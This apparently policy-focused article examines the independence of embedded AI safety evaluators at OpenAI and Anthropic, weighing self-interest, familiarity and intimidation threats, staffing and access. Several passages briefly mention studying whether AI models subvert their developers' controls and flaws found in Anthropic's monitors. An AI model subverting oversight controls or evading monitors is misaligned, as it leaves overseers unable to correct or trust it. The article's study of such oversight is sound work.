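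NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly is unlikely to do so if the company has to know first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

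OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. The terms support that view, though OpenAI could still fulfil the commitment later. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, after the pilot.

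Developers also want time to act on what evaluators find. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but for a finding about a model's character, it would mainly give the company time to prepare its response, and people might use the model for longer without knowing about the problem.

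### Five threats to an auditor's independence

Accountants have dealt with similar problems for much longer. The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants describes five threats to an auditor's independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Such a threat calls for a safeguard, or for the auditor to step aside if no safeguard would be enough, but it doesn't prove that the auditor is biased.

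*Self-interest* is a threat when an auditor could gain from a favourable verdict. METR and Transluce are stricter about direct payment than accountants, whose fees normally come from the company they audit. But free model use is also worth money, as Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that RAND was always meant to pass this money to METR, but admits having no proof.

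Goodfire raises the clearest question of self-interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its assessments, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence than the other three assessments do.

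*Self-review* means checking work that the auditor helped to produce. Apollo Research helped OpenAI stress-test its training against scheming, and will now investigate, among other questions, whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls. The threat is modest because Apollo tested the method rather than designing it, but Apollo would have to be willing to find that its earlier tests had missed something. The threat is greater for Goodfire if it helps fix a training run and then reports on how well the run went. The accountants' code concerns people, but the same problem arises when evaluators use a developer's model to read transcripts of that model's behaviour.

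There is less sign of *advocacy*, where an auditor promotes a client's position so strongly that the auditor loses objectivity. METR, Transluce and Apollo Research have been open about the limits of their access. But evaluators have argued publicly for embedded access and now have some, so they could find it awkward to report that it was of little use.

*Familiarity* makes an auditor too sympathetic to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges adds that Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that several prominent METR employees previously held prominent roles at Coefficient Giving.

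Embedding could strengthen such ties, since evaluators will share an office with the people whose work they assess. Audit firms limit familiarity by regularly replacing the person who leads an audit. That is difficult in AI safety, where few people have the skills and many of them already know each other. Another remedy is a *cooling-off period* before an evaluator can take a job with the company. In the US, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's arrangements include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

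*Intimidation* includes any pressure that discourages an auditor from being objective. METR can be under this pressure without any threat, because it knows that a developer can end a voluntary arrangement. Gyges thinks METR therefore has no real authority over Anthropic. OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce's main protection is that it will publicly report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

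Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. That addresses one source of self-interest, but most of the other problems don't involve shares. Gyges suggests a public review of METR's ties by an accounting firm. This would cost little compared with what METR has raised, and could show which ties matter.

### Can so few people check a developer?

Gyges also thinks METR is too small. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six people now at Anthropic would be about a sixth of METR's staff, and METR has agreed to assess OpenAI as well. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to take evaluators away from other work, such as testing models before release, because so few organisations are qualified to do either. METR can probably afford to grow, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the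 six months to August, but recruiting experienced evaluators may be harder than raising money.

The comparison of staff numbers makes the problem look worse than it is. A bank examiner doesn't read every loan file, and six people can learn a great deal from a well-chosen sample. Their number matters less than whether they can choose the sample themselves and look without warning. Charnock and colleagues include unannounced visits among the options for timing an assessment. A team that sees only what a developer selects could miss a problem, however large or careful the team is.

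The evidence for METR's independence is mixed. METR has broadly agreed with the overall risk rating in each Anthropic assessment it reviewed. A rigorous evaluator would have done so if the ratings were right, but a lenient one would have done so even if they were wrong, so the agreement is little evidence of independence. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's arguments and the flaws it found in the company's monitors are better evidence, because a lenient evaluator would have had less reason to look for or publish them.

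METR has also claimed less for itself than some of its supporters and critics suggest. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Gyges's strongest objection is therefore to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have state power behind them, whereas METR can publish its findings but can't make Anthropic change anything. Gyges also blames METR for not correcting the comparison.

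The other evaluators are similarly cautious about embedded assessments. Transluce says they can't replace other forms of public transparency and oversight. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warns that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. It proposes that each assessment test specific safety claims the developer has made. The four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) follow this approach. For instance, a single clear case would disprove a claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, while a general statement that a model is well aligned is much harder to disprove.

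Evaluators also need more than access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they assess, and that their results are hard to compare when their methods are inconsistent. Other researchers may need a model's weights to repeat a test, but embedded evaluators will rarely be able to share them.

Voluntary assessment can also put the more open developers at a disadvantage. An evaluator's records may become evidence in court, as happened when a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that admits no evaluators avoids this risk. Requiring all large developers by law to undergo assessment would reduce this disadvantage. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its safety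 requirements. But if developers choose and pay these auditors, the auditors still have a financial interest in keeping them satisfied. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their access and independence.
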